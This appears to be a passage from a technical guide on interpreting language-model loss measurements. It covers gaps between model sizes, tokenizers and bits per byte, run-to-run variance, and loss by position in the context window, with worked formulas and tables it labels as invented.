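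All three studies agree that how parameters are counted accounts for a large part of the gap. They differ on what else is needed, partly because they tried to explain different numbers. Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73, a figure Kaplan's group had already tried to correct for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warm-up and the old parameter count, they got 0.72. They therefore needed both errors to get close to the figure that Pearce and Song attribute mainly to the parameter count. Pearce and Song's simulation also starts at 790 parameters, where almost the whole model is embeddings, so the counting method can affect the result more there than in Porian's range. It seems most likely that the counting method is the largest single cause of the gap and that the warm-up and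 batch size widened it.

In a plot of loss against model size, the effect of training choices on the loss matters more than their effect on the exponent. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the shorter warm-up and the tuning each lowered the best loss by as much as 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at large ones. An untuned recipe can therefore put small models at a disadvantage and exaggerate how much size lowers the loss.

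Skipping the decay has the opposite effect. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the decay lowers the loss of larger models more than that of smaller ones at the same settings, so comparing models without it understates the larger model's advantage. Such errors can also cancel out. Porian and colleagues noticed that their first and last curves of loss against compute almost coincided, because the excess loss from the poor recipe happened to offset the missing compute.

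These problems affect Kaplan's line for models near convergence less, since the schedule made little difference to runs that continued long enough. Shorter runs can be compared if each size is tuned separately and every run finishes its decay. Most of the tuning can be done on small models, where it matters most and takes the least compute. Porian and colleagues judged afterwards that tuning only models of up to 57 million parameters would have given them similar settings for about 7% of the compute they used in the search.

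### How much text each model has processed

Pythia is a convenient family for studying size because its members differ in little else. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained for 143,000 steps on the same 300 billion tokens. The number of training tokens per parameter therefore falls as size increases, from about 4,300 at 70 million parameters to about 730 at 410 million and 25 at 12 billion.

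Comparing models trained on the same number of tokens shows how additional parameters affect loss when the text is fixed. The largest model used about 170 times as much compute as the 70-million-parameter one, so this comparison does not show which size makes the best use of a given amount of compute.

A third question is how far ahead the larger model would be if text were not the limit. The gap at 300 billion tokens equals that lead only if model size and data affect loss separately. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted a formula in which the two interact, and it gives approximately these losses.

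| Training tokens | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 2.89 | 2.52 | 0.37 |
| 300 billion | 2.65 | 2.16 | 0.49 |

If model size and training tokens interact in this way, the loss gap between two Pythia models at 300 billion tokens would probably be wider at a trillion.

Unequal amounts of training text cause larger errors. In the same table, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens has a loss only 0.12 nats lower than a 100-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion. If the token counts are swapped, the gap is 0.73 nats. Both gaps mix the effect of size with the effect of the amount of training text, which can easily happen when comparing models from different developers.

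Pythia's intermediate checkpoints are copies of each model saved during training, and Van der Wal and colleagues list 154 per run. A checkpoint at 30 billion tokens is not equivalent to a model whose training was planned to end there, because the learning rate in these runs decays only once, over the whole of training. Larger models are probably hurt more by the missing decay, which would distort how the gap between sizes appears to change with the amount of text. Ajroldi and colleagues avoided the problem by branching off a separate decay at each of several amounts of text, and these decays took up nearly 79% of their compute.

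Very long training can also hurt the smallest models. In van der Wal and colleagues' runs, models below 410 million parameters became less accurate on multiple-choice tasks between roughly 20 billion and 200 billion tokens of training. They link this to earlier work on small models whose vectors have too few dimensions for the many distinctions the output layer has to make. Although this result concerns task accuracy rather than loss, it is a reason to look at more than the final checkpoint.

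### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss per token is an average over predictions, and the number of predictions in a passage depends on the tokenizer. In *Unpacking Tokenization* (2024), Goldman, Caciularu and colleagues built six English tokenizers by the same method, varying only the amount of text used to choose the vocabulary, and ran each on the same body of text. The tokenizer built from a million documents produced 9.3 million tokens, the one built from ten documents produced 15.1 million, and one that treats every character as a token produced 39.5 million.

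To compare models with different tokenizers, one can add up each model's loss over the whole text and divide by a quantity that does not depend on the tokenizer, usually the number of bytes in the text.

Bits per byte = (loss per token in nats × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. In plain English text, nearly every character takes one byte, so the number of single-character tokens approximates the number of bytes. The next table uses Goldman's token counts with invented losses.

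| Tokenizer | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a million documents | 9.34 million | 3.00 nats | 28.0 million nats | 1.02 |
| Built from ten documents | 15.13 million | 2.00 nats | 30.3 million nats | 1.11 |
| Single characters | 39.48 million | 0.75 nats | 29.6 million nats | 1.08 |

The first model has by far the highest loss per token but the lowest total loss on the text. It makes fewer predictions, and each one covers about four characters.

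The same arithmetic works for published results if the researchers report their average token length. In Kaplan and colleagues' dataset, a token averages 4.3 characters, so their fitted loss of 2.38 nats per token for a model with a billion parameters is about 0.80 bits per character. Comparing this with Hoffmann's figure would require the average token length for Hoffmann's tokenizer. Bits per byte corrects for differences in tokenization, but the test texts would still differ, and some texts are harder to predict than others.

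Within one family, the conversion divides every loss by the same number. It does not change the order of the models or the exponent, so loss per token is good enough for comparing them.

Two effects of the tokenizer remain after conversion. A context window of 1,024 tokens holds about 4,300 characters with Goldman's best tokenizer but only 1,024 when each token is a single character, so one model can use about four times as much preceding text. A poor tokenizer may also hurt small models more than large ones. Goldman and colleagues measured task scores, not held-out loss. On a summarising task, their 1-billion-parameter model outscored the 10-million-parameter one by 6.8 points with the best tokenizer and by 16.8 with single characters. If loss follows the same pattern, the tokenizer may cause part of the gap between model sizes even when every model uses the same one.

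### The test text

Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on other kinds of text differed from its loss on the original test set by a nearly constant offset. Subtracting one model's loss from another's cancels this offset, so the gap between model sizes was about the same on books as on web pages. The offset grew very slowly with model size, so larger models gained slightly less on unfamiliar text than on the kind they had trained on. Among models with the same loss on the original test set, the offset did not depend on training time or number of layers. These results come from one group's models, tested on four other collections of mostly English prose. Two models from different families can have very different offsets on code, for example, if only one of them trained on much code.

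Leaked test text is a more serious problem because it can lower one model's loss more than the other's. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 nats and a large one 2.5, and 2% of the test tokens come from passages that were in the training data. If only the large model has enough capacity to memorise those passages, its average loss falls to 2.45. The gap grows from 0.50 to 0.55 nats, and the extra 0.05 comes from memorisation rather than better prediction of new text.

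The basic protection is to divide the collection into training and test sets by document before training, so that no document is in both. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a fixed test set of this kind. A news story or licence text that appears on many pages can still end up in both sets, so researchers also need to search for copies. The original Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on a collection with duplicates removed and the other on a collection with duplicates left in. The additional runs by van der Wal and colleagues used the collection with duplicates. For a model whose training data is secret, the safest test text is text written after its training ended, though new pages can quote old ones.

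### How much is chance

Kaplan and colleagues give two figures for how much loss varies between training runs. The first is about 0.02 nats between random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the text. The second is 0.05 nats, which they estimated from experiments with many learning-rate schedules on a model of 3 million parameters. They don't reconcile the two or say whether either is a standard deviation. The larger figure could reflect only the spread of many runs, or it could include small real differences between the schedules.

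Newer measurements are mostly lower. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on groups of five runs that differed in starting weights, text order, or both. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* covers another source of random variation, the choice of training documents, using three independent samples of a billion tokens each. The table also includes two studies that tested small models with several seeds.

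| Study | Models | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb | Small models, at losses below 3 | About 0.002 |
| Porian and colleagues, OpenWebText2 | Small models, at a loss of 3 | About 0.01 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 0.008 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.003 |
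| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion parameters, 1 billion distinct tokens | 0.0002 to 0.003 |

The first two rows suggest that the training text is one reason Kaplan's figures are high. Porian's group trained similar models on both collections and found much more variation on the one that resembles Kaplan's, possibly because its documents differ in length. In Ajroldi's runs, the variation was also up to three times larger with a high learning rate or a small batch. In the 300-million-parameter models, varying only the starting weights or only the order of the text produced almost as much variation as varying both, so fixing one of them does little to make a comparison more reliable.

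The difference in loss between two single runs varies more by chance than the loss of either run, by a factor of about 1.4 if the runs vary independently. If each run's loss has a standard deviation of 0.003 nats, a gap of 0.01 is probably real. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the gap has to be nearly 0.06. The corrected version of Hoffmann's formula predicts that doubling a model from 1 to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.08 nats, and doubling it from 10 to 20 billion lowers it by 0.03. Chance is therefore a minor problem when comparing models that differ tenfold in size and a serious one when comparing models of similar size, especially large models that are too expensive to train twice.

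A standard deviation also gives little warning of runs that go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five sizes. Two of the 50 runs had unusual final accuracy, and they were the only ones with spikes in their training loss. Both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, so someone training a single model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting such a run.

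When a model takes too much compute to train more than once, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. This measure was designed for benchmark scores. It may underestimate how much loss varies between runs, because the checkpoints share the same starting weights and training history, and the weights barely change by the end of a learning-rate decay.

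Using a finite test set also adds random error to the measured loss. Porian and colleagues put this error at 0.001 to 0.002 nats for 160 million tokens, and it was smaller in Ajroldi's runs, which used 838 million. Much of it cancels if both models are tested on the same text, because a passage that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

Models trained from different seeds can have similar average losses but assign different probabilities to individual tokens. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much these probabilities differed between seeds. Late in training, the larger models began to agree more again across seeds, but the smaller ones did not. Disagreement was greatest for rare tokens and for content words such as nouns. Comparing a small and a large model on a few hundred rare words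 therefore requires several seeds, even if the average loss hardly varies between them.

### Checking a published comparison

- Find out which parameters the count includes, and how much of the smallest model is embeddings.
- Check whether the researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size for each size, and whether every run completed its decay.
- Look up the number of training tokens for each model. If the numbers differ, the gap is not an effect of size alone.
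- Across different tokenizers, accept only bits per byte or an equivalent, on the same text and with similar lengths of context.
- Ask where the test text came from and what kept copies of it out of the training data.
- Compare the gap with the variation between seeds for similar models and settings. If there was one run per size, look for loss spikes.

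## Loss at each position in the sequence

A model's average loss over a window combines predictions made from almost no context with predictions made from hundreds or thousands of tokens. Researchers separate them in two ways. In position averaging, they average the loss at each position in the window. In context truncation, they have the model predict each token in a fixed set many times, using more of the preceding text each time. Both methods give a curve of loss against context length, but the two curves can differ.

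### Position averaging and context truncation

Position averaging is cheap, because a single run of a transformer over a window produces a prediction at every position. For M test sequences, the loss at position T is

L(T) = −(1/M) × [ln p₁(T) + ln p₂(T) + … + ln p_M(T)]

where p₁(T) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position T of the first sequence, and so on. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, used about 33,000 test sequences of 65,536 tokens each. Even then the curve was jagged, so they smoothed it over 101 neighbouring positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) instead groups positions into bins that double in width: 1–2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on, which makes 11 bins for a window of 2,048 tokens. The last bin holds half of all the positions, so a plain average of the bins would not equal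 the model's average loss.

Some papers plot perplexity over the first T tokens. Lin and colleagues warn that this curve can keep falling after the model has stopped benefiting from more context. Suppose the loss averages 2.8 nats over the first 5,000 positions and is 2.5 at every later position. The running average still falls from 2.65 at position 10,000 to 2.575 at position 20,000.

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, truncated the context by sliding a window along each document one token at a time. The model predicts token 101 from 100 tokens of context when the window starts at the document's first token, from 99 when it starts at the second, and so on. This produces predictions for each token from every context length up to 1,023, as far as the document allows. It requires one run of the model for every token in the document.

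One study tested three models on 20,672 tokens from eight English documents. For GPT-J, which has 6.1 billion parameters, the loss on most parts of speech levelled off after 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns had the highest loss when the context was short, but their loss kept falling and dropped below that of common nouns at 162 tokens, presumably because a name is easier to predict once the text has mentioned it.

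Only truncation holds the target words fixed. In position averaging, the tokens at positions 10 and 500 are different, and if every window starts at the beginning of a document, they also come from different parts of it. This matters because a word's place in a document can affect how hard it is to predict. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) describes a 2002 experiment by Genzel and Charniak in which words later in a document were harder to predict for models that could use only the last few words. The paper notes that the original hypothesis was that the difficulty stays constant when a predictor can use the whole preceding text.

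An invented example shows the size of error this could cause.

| Target tokens | Loss with 9 tokens of context | Loss with 499 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Those at position 10 | 4.0 | not available |
| Those at position 500 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

Average loss falls by 0.8 nats between positions 10 and 500, from 4.0 to 3.2, but the two averages are taken over different words. For the words at position 500, the additional 490 tokens of context lowered the loss by 1.1 nats.

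Starting the windows at random places removes most of this bias. Lin's group used a dataset in which each sequence has been rotated by a random amount, with the tokens pushed off one end reattached at the other. A token at any position is then equally likely to come from any part of the text. Lin and colleagues argue that the difference in loss between positions 90 and 100 then shows how much the model gains from tokens about 90 places back. Position averaging then estimates the same curve as truncation, but it uses different tokens at each point, which adds noise.

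Both procedures average over all tokens, but distant text affects only a few of them. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) therefore measures loss only on tokens that depend on distant text. These are tokens that a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicts well from the full context but less well from local chunks of 4,000 tokens. This makes long-range effects easier to see, but the result depends on the reference model and no longer describes typical text.

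### Why an ideal predictor cannot get worse

An ideal predictor gives every possible next token its true probability. Its average loss equals the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the next token given the context. More context cannot raise this average, because the predictor could ignore the extra tokens.

More context can raise the uncertainty about the next token in individual cases, even when it lowers the average. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, so the uncertainty is 0.33 nats. With one more token of context, A becomes certain 80% of the time, and A and B become equally likely the other 20%. The uncertainty rises to 0.69 nats in the second case, but the average over both cases falls to 0.14 nats.

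The guarantee also requires the same target tokens at every context length. If the later tokens in documents are harder to predict, even an ideal predictor's loss can rise with position.

A real model's loss can rise as its context grows. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, split the loss into the conditional entropy, which falls with longer context, and the model's distance from the ideal predictor, which they expect to grow because longer contexts are harder to learn from. They trained small versions of GPT-2 with different window lengths on 200 to 750 million tokens. For each amount of training text, the loss on held-out text was lowest at a particular window length and rose beyond it. That length increased with more training text.

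*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) similarly reports that lengthening the training window first improved next-token prediction and then made it worse. The best window tended to be longer for test sets with longer passages. Both experiments compare separately trained models, so they don't show that loss rises with position in any one model's window.

### Shannon's data and Hilberg's hypothesis

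In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character of an English text from the characters before it, and used their guesses to bound the conditional entropy. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), Shannon thought that the conditional entropy levelled off at around 100 characters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fitted a decline proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters of context.

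If the conditional entropy levels off above zero, each new character adds at least a fixed amount of information on average, however long the text. If it instead keeps falling as 1/√N, the total information in a text grows only as the square root of its length. A text four times as long would contain twice as much information, and the average per character would approach zero as the text gets longer.

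A weaker version of Hilberg's hypothesis allows for a floor. It gives the entropy of a passage of N characters as

H(N) = hN + A × N^β

with β between 0 and 1. The conditional entropy is approximately the slope of this expression, h + Aβ × N^(β−1), so it falls as a power law towards the floor h. Estimating h has the same difficulty as estimating the irreducible loss, because it requires extrapolation. But one can test the power law without knowing h, by measuring how much information two neighbouring passages of length n share:

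2H(n) − H(2n) = (2 − 2^β) × A × n^β

The terms in h cancel. *L²M* (2025) estimated this quantity with language models and found that it grew as a power law. The result supports the weaker hypothesis but does not show whether h is zero.

### The shapes fitted to language models

Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, loss fell as a power law in the token's position across a window of 1,024 tokens. They suggested that this pattern could come from correlations in language that weaken as a power law with distance, or be a more general result of the architecture and training.

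Henighan and colleagues described the language curve as a power law plus a constant, and found the same shape for video when they plotted the average loss per frame. For images, the curve did not follow a power law. Their models predicted pixels row by row, and the loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. The architecture was much the same in each case, so the shape must depend on the data. Images also show clearly that averaging by position does not hold the targets fixed, since each position always corresponds to the same place in the picture.

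Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, proposed a hyperbola:

L(T) = a₀ / (1 + a₁T) + a₂

Here a₂ is the level that the loss approaches late in the window, a₀ is roughly the difference in loss between the first token and the last, and a₁ sets how quickly the loss falls toward a₂. Late in the window, doubling the position halves the loss's distance from a₂. The hyperbola was fitted at many points during the training of models with 9.8 million and 58 million parameters on 400 billion tokens. It explained more than 95% of the variation in loss across positions at over 99% of those points, while a power law explained less than 75% at over 95% of them.

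This is good evidence about the start of the window but weaker evidence about the end. The invented example below compares a hyperbola with a power law that has an exponent of 0.5 and its own floor.

| Position | Hyperbola | Power law plus constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 3.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

For this hyperbola, the first 50 positions account for 87% of the variance over the first 1,000, so explained variance mostly measures how well a formula fits those 50 positions. The two formulas agree at position 1,000 but predict different gains from a longer window. Between positions 1,000 and 10,000, the hyperbola falls by less than 0.05 nats and the power law by 0.19.

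More recently, Shi and colleagues found that the loss of well-trained models on web text approximately followed a power law in context length plus a constant.

### Measurements at longer contexts

Scheibner and colleagues extended Shannon's curve to roughly 10,000 characters, a hundred times the length at which Shannon saw it level off. They used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one of which they trained themselves. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the loss was still falling slowly at the longest contexts, with no sign of a floor. It fell much more slowly than one would expect from short contexts, so the result does not confirm Hilberg's 1/√N either. Three of the models gave almost identical results beyond 1,000 characters.

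The loss on English Wikipedia also kept falling, but the loss on poetry was higher and seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues caution that these differences could be due to how much of each genre the models had trained on rather than to the genres themselves.

A growing share of tokens became almost certain, and the uncertainty of the rest slowly shrank. These two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty.

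A continued fall in loss suggests that characters thousands of places apart depend on each other. If each character depended only on a limited number of characters before it, an ideal predictor's loss would stop falling beyond that range. Scheibner and colleagues checked for this dependence without a language model by counting how often pairs of characters occurred at each separation. On C4, the information one character carried about another fell as the separation to the power −0.12, so increasing the separation tenfold reduced it by only about a quarter.

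These correlations could also arise without direct links between distant words. A long passage might gradually reveal its topic or style, making every later word a little easier to predict. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a related account, in which the slow fall in loss comes from remaining uncertainty about the grammar behind the text. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that an account based only on a shared topic would require very low uncertainty once the topic is known, under half a bit per character.

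### How architecture and training change the curve

A model's loss can stop falling at later positions because the extra context contains no more useful information or because the model cannot use that information. Comparing architectures helps to distinguish these explanations. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, on the same text and with the same context window as their transformers. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs did as well as the transformers on early tokens but worse on later ones.

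Lin and colleagues found a similar difference in much longer windows. They trained transformers and three newer recurrent designs, Mamba-2, HGRN2 and DeltaNet, with about 760 million parameters each and windows of 16,384 tokens. The recurrent models' loss began to level off at about 5,000 tokens and stopped falling after 10,000, while the transformers' loss fell throughout the training window. The text therefore still contained useful information beyond 10,000 tokens, which the recurrent models failed to use.

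Loss at the earliest positions also depends on the length of the training window. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on windows of only 8 tokens. Even fairly small ones predicted the earliest tokens better than the largest models trained on 1,024-token windows, because all of the small models' capacity was used for those tokens. The first 8 positions make up 0.8% of a 1,024-token window, so lowering the loss there by one nat would reduce the window's average loss by only 0.008 nats.

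A long-window model's early loss is therefore higher than it needs to be, even for a model of its size. Part of the drop along its curve reflects this excess rather than the value of the extra context. The four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested fit this explanation, since their results differed considerably below 100 characters of context.

The shape of the curve also changes during training. Kaplan and colleagues observed that a model learns short-range patterns before long-range ones. In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, the loss at short contexts quickly approached its final value, while the loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. Stopping a run early therefore makes the curve look too flat at long contexts.

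### Errors in how the windows are filled

Developers usually prepare training text by joining shuffled documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cutting the result into windows of equal length. If they prepare the test text the same way, the token at position 500 may have only 30 tokens of its own document before it. Kaplan's collection averages about 1,130 tokens per document. If boundaries fell at random at that rate, 64% of tokens at position 500 would have only their own document as context, compared with 41% at position 1,000. The curve would then understate the benefit of a long context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* avoids the problem by resetting the context at each new document.

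Giving every document its own window creates a different problem, because only long documents reach the late positions. Suppose half the test documents are news items of 300 tokens with a loss of 3.5 nats at every position, and half are long reports with a loss of 2.8. The average loss is 3.15 up to position 300 and 2.8 after it, a drop of 0.35 nats, even though context doesn't help with either kind of document. Using the same documents at every position solves this, but it means leaving out the short ones. Scheibner and colleagues discarded texts shorter than 4,096 tokens for most of their curves. The result describes only long documents, which may differ from short ones in subject and style.

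The loss measured at each position also depends on where the windows start. In their C4 measurements, Scheibner and colleagues removed a random number of characters, at most 100, from the start of each page, so a character with 10,000 characters of context was always about 10,000 characters into its page. If long web pages become more repetitive towards the end, perhaps because of lists or comments, the loss would fall there even if the extra context didn't help. This would affect their Wikipedia curve less, because they cut long articles into several pieces. That curve also kept falling, though more slowly.

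Starting the context in the middle of a document is a fair test only if the model was trained on text that starts that way. Cífka and Liutkus point out that the usual method of cutting up training text meets this condition, since windows begin at arbitrary places. A model trained only on complete documents might treat a truncated context as the opening of a document. Its loss with short contexts would then be too high, which would exaggerate the benefit of longer ones.

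Loss at positions beyond the training length is harder to interpret, because the model has never had to handle them. Lin and colleagues tested models at up to four times their training length and found that the loss there could depend on the learning rate and the amount of training, with more training often making it worse. The loss also depends on the task. *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (2025) describes models trained on artificial sequences of up to 10 tokens. When the task was to predict the length of a sequence, the loss rose sharply beyond 10 tokens, but when it was to predict the mean, the loss hardly changed. A rise in loss beyond the training length is therefore poor evidence that distant text is useless.

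### Sampling error

Losses on individual tokens vary widely, from almost zero for the end of a common phrase to 10 nats or more for a surprising name. If the standard deviation is 3 nats, the average loss at one position over 10,000 sequences has a standard error of 3/√10,000, or 0.03 nats.

As with average loss, much of this error cancels in a comparison of two models on the same tokens. If s is the standard deviation for each model, r the correlation between their losses, and M the number of sequences, the standard error of the difference is

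s × √(2 × (1 − r)) / √M

| Comparison, with 10,000 sequences | Standard error in nats |
|---|---|
| One model at one position | 0.030 |
| Two models on the same tokens, correlation 0.9 | 0.013 |
| Two models on unrelated tokens | 0.042 |

Testing models on the same tokens reduces noise in this comparison as much as using ten times as many sequences would. Using the same tokens also helps when comparing context lengths for a single model. With truncation, the model predicts the same tokens from each context length, whereas averaging by position compares different tokens, whose losses are only weakly related. A drop of 0.05 nats between two positions could therefore easily be noise, while a gap of 0.05 nats between two models at one position would probably be real.

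Smoothing over 101 positions would cut the error at one position from 0.03 to 0.003 nats if the tokens were independent. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the error falls by less. Smoothing also blurs the start of the curve, where the loss changes fastest. The number of documents can matter more than the number of tokens. With the same assumed spread, the 20,672 tokens that Cífka and Liutkus used would give a standard error of 0.02 nats if they were independent, but they come from only eight documents. Recomputing the curve with each document left out in turn would show whether its shape depends on any one document.

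## Where in the sequence larger models gain

The size gap at a position is the difference in loss between a smaller and a larger model there, so it shows where in the window the larger model's lead appears. Across models that differ a thousandfold in size, Olsson and colleagues found that most of the gap opens within the first ten tokens and that it hardly changes late in the window. The gap would keep widening if larger models kept gaining more from added context than smaller ones do. Other researchers have fitted curves to loss by position, found larger exponents in larger models, and concluded that larger models do use context better. The two findings are compatible, because a single pair of curves can produce both.

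### A drop of 0.4 nats at every size

Olsson and colleagues' six main models have 13 million, 42 million, 200 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and between 4 and 40 layers. All six have a context window of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 65,536, and they trained on the same examples in the same order, with no repeats. These shared conditions remove most of the problems of comparing models from different developers. A second set of much smaller models, with one to six layers, trained on about 10 billion tokens each.

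Olsson and colleagues calculated an in-context learning score at many points in each model's training. The score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Their formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, which only changes the sign. They call these positions somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token the language and the type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token window.

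Early in training the score was below 0.15 nats. In every model with at least two layers, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters, it rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed at about the same level, roughly 0.4 nats, for the rest of training. In the one-layer model it never rose much. A score of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 49% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th.

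Equal scores don't mean equally good predictions. Rearranging the definition gives

larger model's score − smaller model's score = size gap at token 500 − size gap at token 50

so two models with the same score are the same distance apart at both positions. The larger models had a lower loss at every position, and they predicted later tokens best.

The score might be constant only because it compares tokens 50 and 500, so Olsson and colleagues also measured the drop in loss from a range of earlier positions to the last token in the window, token 8,192. The drop still varied only slightly with model size, and from some starting positions it was larger for the small models. Around token 100, the small models' loss was falling slightly faster than the large models'. Olsson and colleagues think the small models were picking up easy information there that the large models had already extracted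 from the first few tokens.

More than half of the difference in loss between large and small models forms in the first ten tokens of the window. After that, small models catch up very slightly in the middle of the window.

The gap between larger and smaller models opens on early tokens, but most of the difference in average loss comes from later ones, because the gap persists at every later position and those positions make up nearly the whole window. If a larger model is 0.5 nats ahead from token 10 onwards, the first ten tokens contribute at most 0.0006 nats to the difference in average loss over 8,192 tokens.

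Loss measured at one position is noisy enough to hide differences of a few hundredths of a nat between scores, so "constant" means constant to about that accuracy. Transformers use attention heads to fetch information from earlier positions, and in the six main models, unusually, some heads can reach back only a fixed distance. This could reduce what models of every size gain from distant text, and models without such heads might differ more.

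### Why the gap opens so early

Larger models may gain because they know more about the world, as Olsson and colleagues suggested, or because they are better at detecting patterns from little text, as Kaplan and colleagues suggested.

One of Kaplan's results makes it hard to choose between these explanations. In models with a window of 1,024 tokens, loss fell steadily with model size at every position except the first. The first token has no text before it, so the best possible prediction is how often each token appears there, which even a small model can learn. The gap between small and large models is therefore near zero at the first token and appears only once there is some context.

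This rules out the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, in which a larger model has a fixed advantage that doesn't depend on the preceding text. The advantage would appear a few tokens into the window whether the larger model stored more facts or is better at recognising from a few words which fact is relevant, so loss by position cannot show how much each contributes.

A third possibility is that small models use little of their capacity for the earliest tokens because these make up so little of a long window, while large models have enough capacity for both early and late tokens. Kaplan's models with 8-token windows had low early losses, which fits this explanation. If it accounts for much of the early gap, that gap should shrink when both sizes train on ten-token windows. It probably does not account for all of the gap, because small models also do worse at late positions, where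 training strongly favors accurate predictions.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* provides newer evidence by varying the number of distinct parameters while holding computation per token fixed. It compares a standard model of about 3 billion parameters with a looped model of about 2.45 billion, which applies one block of layers twice. Both run 36 layers for each token, but the looped model has 28 distinct layers. Both were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The looped model had a higher loss throughout the context window, and the gap was largest over the first eight tokens and shrank as the context grew.

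The looped model's higher loss on early tokens would be expected if parameters mostly store knowledge that helps when there is little text to go on, but the number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation. The same experiment included a model that started with four layers and grew to 36 by copying layers during training. It ended with as many parameters as the standard model, yet it also had higher loss on early tokens, and it had lower loss from around position 1,000. A training method can therefore shift loss from late positions to early ones without changing the model's final size. Each design was trained only once.

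### Steeper curves in larger models

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss at each token position T for several model sizes. The fits run from 4.0 + 3.2/T^0.47 for the smallest model to 2.3 + 5.4/T^0.62 for the largest. The larger model has the higher exponent, so its loss approaches its own limit faster as the context grows. This could easily be mistaken for evidence against Olsson's result. The table shows the losses calculated from both formulas, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

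| Position | Smallest model | Largest model | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.08 | 3.60 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 4.51 | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| 500 | 4.17 | 2.41 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 4.12 | 2.37 | 1.75 |

Between tokens 50 and 500, the smallest model's loss falls by 0.34 nats and the largest model's by 0.36. About 85% of the gap between them at position 1,000 is already there at position 10. Kaplan's fits therefore show nearly the same pattern as Olsson's paper, though they were published two years earlier and based on different models and text. In both, the gap opens early and the loss curves are almost parallel after that. The larger model's higher exponent mostly describes how its loss falls over the first few dozen tokens.

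The other main evidence comes from Llama 2 Long, a set of models that Meta made by training its Llama 2 models on a further 400 billion tokens in long sequences. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, fitted the loss of the 7-, 13-, 34- and 70-billion-parameter versions as

L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ

where c is the length of the context and each size has its own α, β and γ. For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplied the part of the loss above γ by about 0.7, which makes β about 0.5. If the loss were 0.10 nats above γ, doubling the context would bring it to 0.07. The larger models had larger values of β, and Xiong and colleagues concluded that they use context more effectively.

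The models also differed in training sequence length and learning rate. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models trained on sequences of 32,768 tokens, while the 34- and 70-billion models trained on sequences of 16,384. The two larger models also used half the learning rate, because their loss did not fall steadily at the higher one. Using longer sequences trains a model more on distant text and less on the start of a sequence, so it can change the shape of the curve even if size has no effect on it. Comparing the 7-billion model with the 13-billion one, or the 34-billion with the 70-billion, avoids this problem. However, each of those comparisons covers only about a factor of two in size, so a real trend would be small.

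The fit itself adds uncertainty. As with loss against model size, the floor and the exponent are estimated from the same points, so an error in γ produces an error in β. Even if the values of β were exactly right, it would not follow that larger models gain more from a long context.

### Two curves that fit both findings

Take two invented models with the following losses at position T:

small model: 2.5 + 2.592/T^0.3

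large model: 2.2 + 4.137/T^0.5

The gaps in the table are again calculated before rounding.

| Position | Small model | Large model | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.80 | 3.51 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 3.30 | 2.79 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 2.90 | 2.39 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 2.70 | 2.26 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.30 |

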